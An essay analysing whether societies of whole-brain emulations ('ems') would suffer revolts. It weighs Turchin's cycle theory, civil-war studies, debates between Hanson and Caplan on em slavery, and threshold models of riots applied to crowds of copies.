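elite competition = (1/ε) × (e/s)

state distress = (public debt/GDP) × (1 − T)

Here w is a typical worker's wage and ε is the average elite income, both divided by GDP per head. There are e elites and s government posts per head of population, and T is the share of people who trust the government. The index multiplies its three factors, so if all three rise by half, it more than triples. A low value for any one factor holds the whole index down, so a solvent and trusted government could withstand a lot of poverty and ambition.

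Elite numbers count twice in the index. The model assumes that elites divide among themselves whatever the economy produces beyond workers' wages, so with more elites, each gets less. In symbols, ε = (1 − λw)/e, where λ is the share of the population that works. Substituting this into the second factor gives

elite competition = e² / (s × (1 − λw))

so doubling the number of elites quadruples the competition among them. A fall in wages has two effects on this factor. It leaves more for elites to share, which eases competition at first, but it also draws more people into the elite. In the model, e grows whenever wages are below a certain threshold, and grows faster the further below it they are.

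Goldstone found that the index rose before the English Civil War. The method also worked for the French Revolution of 1789 and for nineteenth-century revolutions in France and Germany. For the modern United States, Turchin and Korotayev could calculate the index only from 1958, when regular polling on trust in government began. Including trust in an index meant to predict unrest is a problem, because riots and a poor official response to them can reduce trust.

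### The evidence for cycles

Turchin's long cycle lasts two to three centuries, with roughly a century of order followed by a century of recurring internal war. He reports it in ancient Rome, medieval and early modern Europe, China, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. The intervals vary, and he calls the pattern a statistical tendency rather than a strict cycle. Within the violent phase he finds a shorter cycle of about 50 years, which kilo-ems would live through in about 18 days.

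Turchin attributes the shorter cycle to memories of civil war. A civil war starts with acts of revenge that provoke more revenge, and continues until most people want peace on almost any terms. The most violent leaders die or lose their followers. People who lived through the war then keep the peace for the 20 to 30 years they are in charge. Their successors have no such experience and fight again if the original pressures remain. Turchin calls this the "fathers-and-sons" dynamic and treats it as an addition to structural-demographic theory.

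The evidence for a 50-year cycle is thin. Turchin plots the Roman and French records in blocks of 25 years, so a 50-year cycle appears as a bad block followed by a good one. This is the fastest alternation that the data can show, and random variation often looks like that. He plots the Chinese data in blocks of ten years, which could show a 50-year cycle much more clearly, and finds none.

His data on the United States are more detailed. He gathered 1,590 incidents of political violence between 1780 and 2010 in which at least one person died. Riots made up 56 percent and lynchings 28 percent, and the rest included assassinations, terrorism and shooting rampages. He left out the Civil War, whose 620,000 battle deaths would have far outnumbered all the other deaths, and treated conflicts with Native Americans before 1890 as external wars. To check how complete his database was, he compared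 two sources that together listed 730 riots. Only 115 appeared in both, so he estimated that the database contained about half of all reported riots. That is enough to compare periods if the missing riots are spread fairly evenly over time.

The incidents cluster in time, with few in the early nineteenth century and the 1940s and 1950s, and many from about 1860 to 1920. Turchin's analysis picked out one rhythm of roughly 150 years and another of about 50, with peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970. But the 230 years he studied contain only one complete long wave, from about 1800 to 1950, which is shorter than the waves of two to three centuries he describes elsewhere. Three peaks are also weak evidence for a 50-year cycle, and the peak expected around 1820 did not occur. The 50-year pattern nearly disappears when he measures deaths per head of population instead of incidents, which he attributes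 to a few very bloody events dominating the death toll. For example, the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people, accounts for the whole peak in the 1990s.

He explains the missing peak by saying that the slow cycle can strengthen or suppress peaks in the faster one, and that the 1820s fell in a calm part of the slow cycle (Live Science, *Will the US Really Experience a Violent Upheaval in 2020?*). This explanation is possible, but it makes the 50-year cycle hard to refute, because a missing peak can be counted as suppressed rather than as evidence against the cycle.

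### The forecast for the 2010s

In 2010 Turchin predicted in *Nature* that the next decade was likely to bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. Turchin (2020) recalls in *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020* that *Nature* had asked several scientists for forecasts, and that his model's results for the United States had frightened him. The published forecast was very short, and he later set out the model and data in a longer article.

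Turchin and Korotayev checked the forecast against a database of political events that ran to 2018. In the United States, riots and anti-government demonstrations became about ten times as frequent after 2010. Britain followed the same pattern, and unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain. Riots had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, so extending the trend would have given the wrong forecast. The forecast succeeded, and the United States had further large protests and riots in 2020, after the first version of the assessment was complete.

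It is unclear how much this supports the theory, because the forecast was only that unrest would rise, and a guess would have had a fair chance of being right. Turchin and Korotayev also counted peaceful demonstrations, which outnumbered riots five to one in the United States after 2010. Turchin's 2012 paper had excluded them as a normal part of democracy, not instability. This objection doesn't apply to the increase in riots, but that increase started from a very low level.

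Another difficulty is that unrest rose in all five countries together after 2010, although its earlier peaks had come at different times. A shared cause, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of social media, would explain this more easily than slow pressures reaching a critical level in five countries at once. Turchin and Korotayev accept that countries in a connected world are not independent cases. The 50-year cycle, which they left out of the model, was also due to peak around 2020, so even on Turchin's own account the rise could have had two causes.

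They rely more on historical tests. They list about twenty crises, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt, that researchers have studied in detail using several datasets, and report that the theory's predictions hold up well. They concede that Goldstone's first tests were partly circular, because he used some of the same data to build the theory, but say that most later tests used new data. They also argue that simpler theories do worse. For example, falling living standards alone explain neither the start nor the end of Russia's Time of Troubles, a period of civil war and famine in the early seventeenth century.

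New data solve the problem of circularity but not of selection, because almost every case on the list is a crisis that happened. A fair test would also include countries that stayed stable even though wages fell, would-be elites multiplied and debts grew. Without them, nobody can say how often high stress leads to collapse. Researchers also tailor the model to each country, which is sensible given how much institutions differ, but lets them adjust the model until it fits.

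The evidence that these pressures contribute to unrest is much stronger than the evidence for any particular cycle length. Forecasting unrest among ems therefore means asking whether these pressures would still exist.

### Which pressures would exist among ems

The cycle in wages would probably disappear. In a farming society, it takes generations for the population to grow until wages fall to subsistence, and workers may do fairly well in the meantime. Among ems, copying would keep wages near subsistence nearly all the time. The mass-mobilisation factor in the stress index might be high, but it would have no slow upward trend to monitor. If poverty makes people revolt, the risk of revolt among ems would be closer to constant than cyclical.

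War would not give workers much relief either. A human population that loses many people but keeps its land has more land per worker afterwards, so wages can rise. If a civil war destroyed ems but spared the hardware, employers could replace them within hours by restarting archived copies. If it destroyed the hardware as well, the survivors would have no more computing power each than before. Either way, wages would soon return to near subsistence, and the step that ends the crisis in Turchin's account would be missing.

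Elite overproduction is harder to predict. A clan with an excellent candidate for a city's finance minister does not need to train a hundred rivals, so there might be fewer disappointed candidates than in a human society. But anyone who copies a serving minister creates another em who remembers holding the office and is just as qualified for it, when the job is already taken. A thousand such copies could be made within hours. The clan could avoid this surplus by making its copies before the promotion or by retiring the extra ones, as long as the minister did not control the archives.

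The most bitter competition might be between clans. If a thousand clans supplied most of the workers but far fewer supplied ministers and generals, many capable clans would have no access to power. Human elite families die out or lose their money, and their claims fade. A clan with safe archives need not die out, so it could remain excluded and resentful for a thousand subjective years. Turchin's theory depends on crises shrinking the elite. Crises might not do this among ems, in which case the competition would be permanent.

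Weak state finances could be a bigger problem for ems than for people now. Suppose a government borrows 1 percent of GDP every year, including what it needs to pay interest. Its debt as a share of GDP eventually settles at 1 percent divided by the economy's growth rate. With growth of about 3 percent a year, roughly the world economy's current rate, the debt settles at about 33 percent of GDP. If the em economy doubled every month, kilo-ems would see growth of only 0.8 percent per subjective year. The same borrowing would then lead to a debt of about 120 percent of a subjective year's GDP, and half of that would build up in a single calendar month. In this respect, em governments would be more like the slow-growing farming states that Goldstone and Turchin studied than like modern states. Prudent governments could borrow less, but they would have to keep doing so for 83 subjective years to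 get the benefit of one doubling.

The 50-year cycle, if it exists, depends on people forgetting the last civil war. Ems do not die of old age, and if their careers last about a century, those who remember a civil war could stay in charge several times as long as human survivors do. A cycle of two such generations would last 200 subjective years, or 73 calendar days, rather than 50 subjective years, or 18 calendar days. Retired veterans could also be slowed down or archived, and a government could wake them when another war seemed likely. It is less certain that they would advise peace, since they might still resent whoever started the last war.

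The memory of a war could also fade much faster among ems than among humans. An employer who found veterans difficult to work with could replace them with copies saved before the war, who would know about it only from records. If many employers did this, a generation without experience of war would arrive in days of subjective time rather than decades.

Archives would also affect how wars end. In Turchin's account, civil wars end partly because the most violent leaders get killed. A leader with a hidden backup could return within minutes. Followers might still desert, and exhaustion might still lead the two sides to make peace. Turchin and Korotayev put the median length of a human period of unrest at 10 to 15 years. Kilo-ems would experience that much time in four to five and a half days, but their unrest could last much longer if their leaders kept coming back.

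## Poverty, inequality and slavery as causes of revolt

Most working ems would live on subsistence wages, though they need not go hungry or feel pain. Hanson doubts that they would mind much. In a passage of his book that Econlib reprints, he writes that poverty hurts less when nearly everyone is poor. He also expects wages to be more equal than they are now, with almost all ems who earn wages earning about the same. But he expects speeds, lifespans and the sizes of families, which for ems means clans, to become much less equal.

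Even with equal wages, ems would have plenty of inequality to resent. Suppose two ems earn the same per subjective hour, but one runs at 1,000 times human speed and the other at 8,000. The faster em earns eight times as much per calendar day but also spends eight times as much on hardware, so it is no richer per subjective hour. But it has higher status, and it fits eight times as much life into the time before the next war or crash. Lifespans would differ far more. A spur might last one hour, while an em who worked for two subjective centuries would live about 1.75 million.

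The first ems might have a grievance that later ones lacked, because they would remember being rich. Hanson expects laboratories to start by scanning high earners at the peak of their careers. Living among other poor ems would not erase that memory, although the first ems would at least have volunteered to be scanned.

Ending spurs, the copies made for a particular task, could also lead to revolt. In Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, the reviewer Ronald Bailey called this a potentially huge source of conflict, since each copy is a full human mind with its own identity. He also suggested that spurs might be unable to rebel, because each gets only the energy and computing time its task requires.

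In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) gave an evolutionary reason to expect uploads to be content. As wages fall, only people who value life even when it is hard will agree to further copying, and most of the population will soon be copies of the few who feel this way most strongly. Lending would speed this up. New copies need loans to buy their hardware, and lenders would look for capable people with modest demands, because they are the most likely to repay.

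### Redistribution between clans

Governments have often tried to reduce resentment by taxing the rich and helping the poor. In *Em Redistribution*, Hanson expects em governments to do less of this. He says political arguments about inequality are mostly about differences in average income between families in the same country, which are among the smallest kinds of inequality. In the United States, financial inequality between families is a third as large as inequality between siblings, and inequality between people in different countries is much larger than either. Governments mostly leave it to parents to deal with inequality between siblings, and they send little money abroad.

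If ems kept these habits, each clan would deal with inequality among its own copies, and cities would send little to one another. That leaves inequality between clans in the same city, where which clan counts as richer depends on whether the government compares members' incomes or clans' total incomes. In an invented example, one clan has a million members who each earn 1.2 times their running costs, and another has 100 members who each earn 50 times theirs. If every member costs the same to run, the large clan's total income is 240 times the small clan's.

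A city that redistributed income between clans by comparing their total incomes would tax a clan of a million poor ems to help a clan of 100 rich ones. Hanson noted a similar problem in 1994. A tax on ems to compensate the humans they displaced would, counted per copy, take from the poor to benefit the relatively rich. Comparing average incomes would instead move money from the 100 rich ems to the million poor ones, but the poor ems' clan would already have more members, more total wealth and probably more influence. Hanson thinks redistribution by average income is more likely, because governments almost never take from large families to help small ones. He still expects little of it, since average incomes would differ less between clans than they do between families now.

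Neither policy would do much about poverty. If the city took everything the 100 rich ems had and shared it among the million poor ones, each poor em would gain an amount equal to half a percent of its running costs. A bigger subsidy, perhaps funded by taxes on biological humans, would help only for a while if clans could copy themselves freely, because they could spend it on more copies until incomes fell back to near subsistence.

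Protest may not lead to redistribution. Hanson reports that over the last two centuries, big increases in top tax rates mostly followed wars in which more than 2 percent of the population served in the military. The top American rate rose from 15 to 67 percent in 1917. Once he accounted for such wars, tax increases were unrelated to a country's wealth, level of democracy or ruling party's ideology.

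### What civil wars suggest about poverty

Poor countries have far more civil wars than rich ones. Fearon and Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, studied 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999. They estimated that the chance of a civil war breaking out within ten years was about 18 percent for a country near the bottom of the income range, 11 percent for one in the middle and 1 percent for one near the top. Once they controlled for income, countries with ethnic and religious diversity or very unequal incomes were no more likely than others to have civil wars.

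Fearon and Laitin argue that poverty leads to civil war largely because poor countries have weak governments, which are short of money, competent officials and reliable police. They add that poverty makes it easier for rebels to find recruits. They do not conclude that poor people rebel because they are poor. Grievances are common and civil wars are rare, and a few hundred guerrillas can keep a war going without wide popular support.

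The economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler put more weight on recruitment in their 2004 study of civil wars from 1960 to 1999. They compared measures of grievance, such as inequality and a lack of political rights, with measures of opportunity, such as raw materials that rebels could loot and young men with poor prospects, and found that opportunity explained far more. They argue that low incomes lead to war because recruits give up little by leaving work.

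These two explanations give different forecasts for ems. An em on a subsistence wage has almost no surplus income to lose, so Collier and Hoeffler's argument suggests that recruits would be cheap. But the wage also pays for the em's hardware. A human guerrilla can live off the land or depend on friendly villagers, while an em that stopped work would have to steal hardware or find a backer before its savings ran out. Running more slowly would not give it more subjective time to plot, because the same savings buy the same number of subjective hours at any speed.

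If weak government rather than poverty itself causes revolt, em poverty might add little to the risk, because em governments could be strong even where income per head is low. Hanson expects rulers to run faster than their subjects and to fill sensitive posts with short-lived copies, or spurs, of people they trust. Police spurs could search private files and report only the crimes they found. An em city has no mountains or forests for rebels to hide in, although hidden hardware might serve the same purpose.

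Oil-producing countries offer a partial test of whether weak government, rather than poverty itself, causes civil war. Their governments can fund themselves from oil without building a proper tax service, so they tend to be weaker than those of other countries with similar incomes. Oil producers have also had more civil wars than those countries, which points to weak government as the cause. But oil is worth fighting over, which could also explain the wars. The safest reading is that poverty would lead to few revolts in a well-run em city and to many more if the government went bankrupt or split.

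Sudden losses of income may be more dangerous than steady poverty. In 2004, Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti published a study of 41 African countries between 1981 and 1999. War also reduces incomes, so a correlation between the two cannot show which caused the other. They therefore used changes in rainfall to identify losses that war had not caused. When growth fell by five percentage points, the chance of a civil conflict the following year rose by more than 12 percentage points, an increase of over half. The effect was about the same in the region's richer and more democratic countries, which suggests that lost income matters under many kinds of government. But drought also reduces tax revenue, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of people becoming poorer from the effect of the state becoming poorer. Antonio Ciccone argued in 2011 that the result depended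 on how the team had measured rainfall and did not hold in newer data.

A power failure or a collapse in demand for their skills could affect ems the way drought affects humans. An em that earns 1.2 times its running costs can no longer support itself if its wage falls by more than a sixth. Hanson suggests that ems short of money could stay free by running more slowly. This would help an em with savings or investments, but not one that lives on wages alone, because an em whose pay for an hour's work is less than an hour's hardware costs loses money at every speed.

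Such a loss would also hit many copies of the same person at once. Hanson expects a few clans to dominate each occupation, so a fall in the price of legal work, for instance, might threaten most members of two or three clans and hardly anyone else.

Research by Lars-Erik Cederman and his colleagues suggests that this kind of inequality is the most dangerous. They argued that earlier studies had found no effect of inequality because those studies compared individuals rather than groups. A 2010 study by Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min classified ethnic groups around the world since 1946 by their access to government. Groups excluded from government were more likely to rebel, especially if they were large, had recently lost power or had fought before. A year later, Cederman, Nils Weidmann and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch combined maps of where groups lived with estimates of local economic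 output. Groups much poorer or much richer than the national average were more likely to fight.

Rulers sometimes exclude a group because they already expect it to rebel, so exclusion may be partly a symptom of conflict. Exclusion is still the cause in this research that is most likely to exist among ems. Members of a clan would share a name, an occupation and a personality, so a government that excluded one of them would probably exclude them all. A clan of a billion well-paid engineers with no say in government could be more dangerous than a clan of a billion poorer clerks with a few members in the cabinet.

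### Whether ems would be slaves

Farrell (2016), in *The Age of Em Won't Happen*, complained that Hanson never settles whether ems are free or enslaved. Hanson sometimes suggests that ems could tell if they had been enslaved and would refuse to cooperate, and sometimes that their enslavement would make little difference to his forecast. Farrell found a fuller account of enslaved minds in the novels of Hannu Rajaniemi, in which rulers reshape and break copied minds to build vast hierarchies of exploitation.

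Caplan (2016) thinks that a large majority of ems would in effect be slaves. He expects people to treat ems worse than they treat other mammals, and more like characters in a video game. He thinks courts would share this attitude, so nothing would stop employers from choosing the most convenient minds and copying them into whatever conditions they liked.

Caplan also thinks threats would work better on ems than they did on human slaves. A slave owner seldom knew how much a person could do, so harsh quotas caused much useless punishment. Caplan wrote on Econlib that an owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90 percent of the slaves. With ems, he argues, an owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel and record what they achieved. The owner could then demand the same from every other copy, on pain of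 torture.

In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson argues that owners have seldom relied on pain for complex work. They used it for what he calls full control, which meant forcing people to do specific things they hated, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. Domestic and skilled slaves often had more freedom to decide how to work, and some kept part of what they earned and eventually bought their freedom. Other owners treated slaves more like debtors and let them choose their own jobs and homes as long as they made their payments, or sold them their freedom outright. Hanson expects full control to be rare among ems because most of their jobs would be complex. For the other jobs, he thinks debt would work about as well as slavery and hurt motivation less.

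In an earlier exchange, Hanson cited research on motivation, and Caplan objected that it mostly covers workers who are free to quit. Caplan's main counterexample is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists feared execution and built a bomb quickly. But the state also rewarded its leading scientists with prizes, cars and country houses, and spies had given them the design of an American bomb, so it is hard to say how much the fear contributed.

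Hanson also argues that ems would earn too little for anyone to profit much from owning them. If an em produces 1 percent more than it costs to run, the owner could easily spend that 1 percent on guards. But Hanson estimates only that wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the hardware cost. At the top of that range, an owner who paid only for the hardware could keep three-quarters of what the em produced, enough to pay for many guards.

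The first ems would have some protection, because scanning would destroy the original brain. Hanson pointed out on Overcoming Bias that, unless someone killed people to scan them, these ems would have to come from volunteers who expected decent treatment. This protection might not last. Hanson concedes that if slavery were legal, an owner could copy a single productive em enough times to fill a whole slave sector. The amount of slavery would therefore depend more on the law, and on how well cities enforced it, than on how many people agreed to be scanned.

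### The record of slave revolt

Few people have had a stronger grievance than slaves, and on Atlantic slave ships they often revolted. The historian David Richardson counted nearly 400 recorded uprisings, and he and his colleagues estimated that about one voyage in ten had one. That is a very high rate for groups of a few hundred people held on board for only months. Crews put down most of the uprisings, even though many took place while the ship was still near the African coast and captives had some hope of getting home.

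Revolts on plantations were rarer and nearly always failed. Virginia's militia put down Nat Turner's revolt of 1831 in about two days. More than 10,000 people took part in the Demerara revolt of 1823, in what is now Guyana, and British forces crushed it within days. Perhaps 60,000 people joined the revolt that began in Jamaica in December 1831, and soldiers and militia defeated it within weeks. Although it failed, the Jamaican revolt helped persuade the British Parliament to abolish slavery in 1833.

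Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, is the great exception, where enslaved people revolted in August 1791 and the country became independent in 1804. Neither their numbers nor harsh treatment explains why this revolt succeeded. Enslaved people were about nine-tenths of the population in both Saint-Domingue and Jamaica, and plantations in both were deadly, but every revolt in Jamaica failed.

Saint-Domingue's rulers, however, were fighting one another. The French Revolution had divided the white colonists, and free people of colour, many of whom owned property or had served in the militia, were demanding equal rights. Spain and Britain went to war with France in 1793, and Spain armed the rebels. French officials then abolished slavery in the colony, partly to win the rebels over. When Napoleon sent an army to restore French control in 1802, yellow fever killed much of it, and a British blockade cut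 off the rest. The rebels also had capable commanders, and many of their soldiers had fought in African wars before traders enslaved them. Rebels elsewhere had brave leaders too, but they did not face an enemy in such disarray.

This fits Fearon and Laitin's emphasis on weak government. It also suggests that enslaved ems would be most likely to win if their owners were already fighting among themselves. Even then, owners who still had the archives could restart their workforce from copies saved before the revolt, an option the planters of Saint-Domingue did not have in August 1791.

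The size of the enslaved population might matter more if the government were weak. Hanson wrote that slaves were usually a minority, and put their share at about 10 percent in the Roman Empire and the American South. Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, pointed out that the figure for the South is far too low. In the southern states he cites, the share ranged from 25 percent in Tennessee to 57 percent in South Carolina. If Caplan were right about ems, the share of ems who were slaves would be higher still, and would include most of the guards and technicians.

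Owners could also treat ems more cruelly if replacements are cheap. Hanson notes that owners with a short-term outlook often worked slaves to death, which led to more revolts. Through most of history, raising a child to working age cost too much to be worthwhile, so owners relied on new captives. An em's owner could replace an exhausted worker with a fresh copy in moments, and would have even less reason to keep the old one in good condition.

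Even if revolts nearly always failed, they could happen very often in calendar time. Jamaica's two largest slave revolts, in 1760 and 1831, were 71 years apart. Kilo-ems, which run a thousand times faster than humans, would live through 71 years in 26 days.

### Selection for docility

Caplan does not expect revolts, because he thinks owners would choose docile minds to copy. He argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners do not have to spend money on frightening them. American slave owners sent rebellious people to "breakers", who tried to beat them into obedience, and picking the right brain to scan would secure obedience more quickly.

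Breaking slaves did not always work. Frederick Douglass's owner hired him out to a breaker named Edward Covey, and after months of beatings Douglass fought back. He escaped in 1838 and became one of the best-known opponents of slavery. An em scanned from a docile person might obey more reliably, but Caplan also expects owners to threaten ems with terrible pain. That could turn even docile ems against their owners, which weakens his argument that revolt is unlikely.

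Hanson doubts that employers would value docility so highly. He found no data on docility in the slave trade, and notes that personality research links it to agreeableness, which is useful in most jobs, but more strongly to neuroticism, which is not. However, his own summary of slave prices reports that buyers in the American South paid more for people when the seller guaranteed that they would not run away. This suggests that buyers valued something close to docility, although it does not show that they would have given up much skill to get it.

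In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson makes the simpler objection that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. He expects typical ems to be as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic champions. Such people may be agreeable and hard-working, but many are also ambitious, so a workforce full of them would have plenty of possible leaders.

Slate Star Codex suggests that, instead of relying on finding the right personality, owners could give workers the equivalent of a permanent dose of stimulants or take control of the parts of the brain that produce pleasure. The review considers control over pleasure worse than slavery. An em whose employer could make it love its work at will would probably never rebel, so slave revolts would be a poor guide to its behavior. Hanson, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, replies that such workers would be less productive, because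 breaks help people work well, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and careers depend on relationships as well as on the task at hand. This is a good reason to expect normal minds in management and research, but a weaker one for routine work that takes an hour.

Even a well-chosen mind could change. Hanson wrote in 1994 that once copies of the most extreme early volunteers dominated the population, values would keep evolving only as fast as they could drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. He also thought that an em with a million copies might try hard to differ from them, including in its values. But he expects older ems to be more trusting and agreeable and to prefer peace to excitement, as older people tend to. That pattern comes from human lives of less than a century, and nobody knows how a person would feel after 200 years of work at a subsistence wage.

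In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) proposes a way to keep ems' loyalties from drifting. An organisation would test copies of an em in staged situations and inspect their software to find out where their loyalties lay. It would then make as many copies as it needed from the saved state that had passed, and replace each one with a fresh copy after a short period of work, before it could change much. Shulman's superorganisms, groups of related ems ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims, would accept this willingly.

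In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objects that the method throws away what the copies learn. Ems adapt to different jobs, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. He thinks ordinary contracts would bring most of the same benefits. An em could agree before copying that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer cover its costs. Such contracts would favour people who accept these terms peacefully, but would not require anything like total devotion. Each copy would remember agreeing, which might make the terms feel fairer, although people often regret promises they remember making.

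How much selection would help also depends on how fast ems run. Kilo-ems live 1,000 times as fast as humans, so if selection made revolts 100 times rarer per subjective year than they are among humans, kilo-ems would still have ten times as many per calendar year. Selection and resetting would have to make revolts 1,000 times rarer per subjective year to match the human rate per calendar year.

Resetting would work best for spurs, who do short tasks and have little to forget. It would destroy much more of the value of managers, commanders and officials, who are useful because of what they have learned over decades. They would also have the most time to change their minds, and would hold the positions from which a discontented em could do the most harm.

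## How copies could organise an uprising or a coup

Most people who want their rulers gone never do anything about it. If a revolt succeeds, everyone who hated the old government benefits, including those who stayed at home. One extra rebel hardly changes the odds of success but may be shot. Each person therefore does best to let others take the risk, and if everyone reasons this way, nobody revolts. Even people who would fight alongside enough others cannot tell how many would join them, because asking is dangerous and everybody looks content when the government punishes dissent.

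Copies of one person would know each other's wishes far better than strangers do. This could make a clan of copies either much harder or much easier to rouse to revolt than a human crowd.

### Why a riot can depend on one person

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) took people's wishes as given and asked how many would act on them. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join a riot before that person does. People have thresholds partly because each rioter's chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows.

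Suppose each of 100 people in a square will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. This threshold is 0 for one person, 1 for another, 2 for another, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody joins in. Newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

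The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

where r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

More realistic crowds can be just as sensitive. Granovetter tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the thresholds are close together, at most about six people riot. When their standard deviation passes about 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100. Granovetter could explain the jump mathematically but saw no obvious sociological reason for it.

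Luck also affects whether a riot spreads. Suppose that every threshold from 0 to 99 percent is equally common in a city, and that crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37 percent of the crowds will contain nobody willing to start. Another 14 percent will contain one person willing to start and nobody willing to be second. About half of all crowds will produce at most one rioter, so two cities with identical populations can have very different histories of rioting.

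Granovetter did not test the model on real riots, and thresholds are hard to measure before anyone acts. The model is more useful as evidence that average discontent is a poor guide to revolt than as a way to predict revolts.

### Why revolutions surprise people

People also lie about what they want. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, calls this preference falsification and uses it to explain why some revolutions surprised nearly everyone. In a September 1977 study, the CIA judged the Shah of Iran very secure, 16 months before he fled. In spring 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. That December his aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired. In early 1917 Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that men of his age would not live to see Russia's great explosion, and the tsar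 fell within weeks.

In Kuran's model, x is what a person privately wants, from 0 for the government's programme to 1 for the opposition's. S is the share of public support that the person expects the opposition to have, with influential people counting for more. The person sides with the opposition if

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Here F is the personal reward for being known as a supporter of the opposition, and f is the reward for being known as a supporter of the government. Each grows with the size of that side. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private one. The condition leaves out the benefit of living under a better government, because one person's stand has almost no effect on who wins.

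As S rises, the opposition has more to offer and the government less, so people with milder objections change sides. Each person therefore has a threshold level of S at which they switch, as in Granovetter's model. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly stronger can start a chain of defections. The discontent this exposes then makes the revolution seem inevitable in hindsight.

Kuran chose three revolutions that took people by surprise, so his cases cannot show how often hidden discontent stays hidden. The theory is also hard to refute, since nobody can directly observe what people privately prefer until they admit it. But it explains how well-informed rulers could be so wrong about their subjects.

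### A crowd of copies

Suppose Granovetter's 100 people are instead 100 copies of one em, in the same position and with the same information, so they all have the same threshold. If it is 0, all 100 riot at once. If it is 1 or more, none of them riots, because no copy will go first. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, point out that a group whose members all have a threshold of 1 doesn't riot, even though it is far more willing to do so than Granovetter's mixed crowd, which riots with an average threshold of 49.5.

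Real people are less consistent than this, and one might throw a rock on impulse. Macy and Evtushenko therefore gave each person a probability of rioting:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.2 × (T − L)))

T is the person's threshold and L is the share already rioting, both in percent. People almost always behave as the simple model predicts when T is far from L, but are unpredictable when the two are close. In a mixed crowd of 100 with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, this unpredictability brought everyone into the riot within about 25 steps.

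They would not do the same for copies. In a large clan whose members all had a threshold of 25 percent, the same formula gives a riot that stalls with less than 1 percent taking part. With a threshold of 21 percent, it stalls with about 2 percent taking part. With a threshold of 19 percent, the whole clan is rioting after about a dozen steps. The result is still close to all or nothing, and a slight worsening of conditions could lead millions of copies to riot together.

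Group size also affects copies differently. Macy and Evtushenko found that large mixed groups started collective action more readily than small ones, because more people meant more chances for a lapse. With a shared threshold of 21 percent, two simultaneous lapses would probably bring in the rest of a group of ten copies. In a clan of a million, the share of lapses would hardly ever be far from 2 percent, well below the threshold. This assumes that copies lapse independently, which they might not, since the same insult could make thousands of them lose their temper at once.

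A more important difference is that copies need not wait to see what the others do. An em copied an hour ago shares almost all its memories with the other copies made at that moment. If it would rebel provided the rest did, it can infer that they feel the same way. It is also less tempted to leave the risk to others, since if it hangs back, it has reason to think the rest will too. A clan might therefore rebel all at once even if, under a threshold model, every member would wait for someone else to go first. The inference is strongest for fresh copies, and after years in different jobs it would be more like guessing what a sibling thinks.

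Preference falsification would be difficult within such a clan, because each member could learn the others' private opinions by examining its own. But the government could also learn what a billion ems thought by studying a few of them, which the Shah's police could not do with Iranians. Em rulers might therefore be surprised less often than human ones, at least by clans whose members had not diverged much.

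The old uncertainty would remain between clans. Suppose ten clans each supply a tenth of a city's workers, and their thresholds are 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90 percent. The first clan rebels, the second follows, and the revolt spreads until it includes the whole city. If the second clan's threshold were 20 instead of 10, the revolt would stop with the first clan. But that would still be a tenth of the city, whereas Granovetter's failed riot was one person breaking a window.

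Cities would also resemble one another more than human cities do. If the same clans supplied most workers everywhere, in similar proportions, there would be little of the chance variation that makes one human crowd riot and another go home. If a clan revolted in one city, every other government would have reason to suspect its own members of that clan, and those members would learn that their relatives were ready to act.

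### Shulman's case for superorganisms

Rebellious copies may agree about what to do but still each care mainly about their own survival. Shulman argues that competition would favour superorganisms, groups of copies whose members accept deletion for the sake of shared aims.

Part of Shulman's argument is that people work much better at some moments than at others, so an organisation could save an em at its best moment, start a copy whenever a short job came up and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. Hanson's spurs would bring some of the same gain, but Shulman expects ems who care about their own survival to resist deletion on this scale.

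He expects more from experiments in training. An organisation could teach thousands or millions of copies of one em by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also try changes to the emulation software that mimic drugs or surgery, most of which would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. Because some discoveries would work only on the em they were tested on, a lineage that started early would keep getting further ahead. It could also profit from its discoveries without relying on patents, because its members would agree to limit their copying to keep their wages up.

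Where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a small advantage in productivity could be decisive. A superorganism whose workers produced 10 percent more from the same hardware could afford nearly 10 percent more rent. Once it had bid the rent up by 5 percent, rivals who had been breaking even could no longer pay to run. A government could ban superorganisms, but in an economy that doubled within weeks, a country that allowed them might soon outgrow the others. Shulman expects other governments to drop their bans or fall under that country's influence, and thinks superorganisms would also be more willing to go to war.

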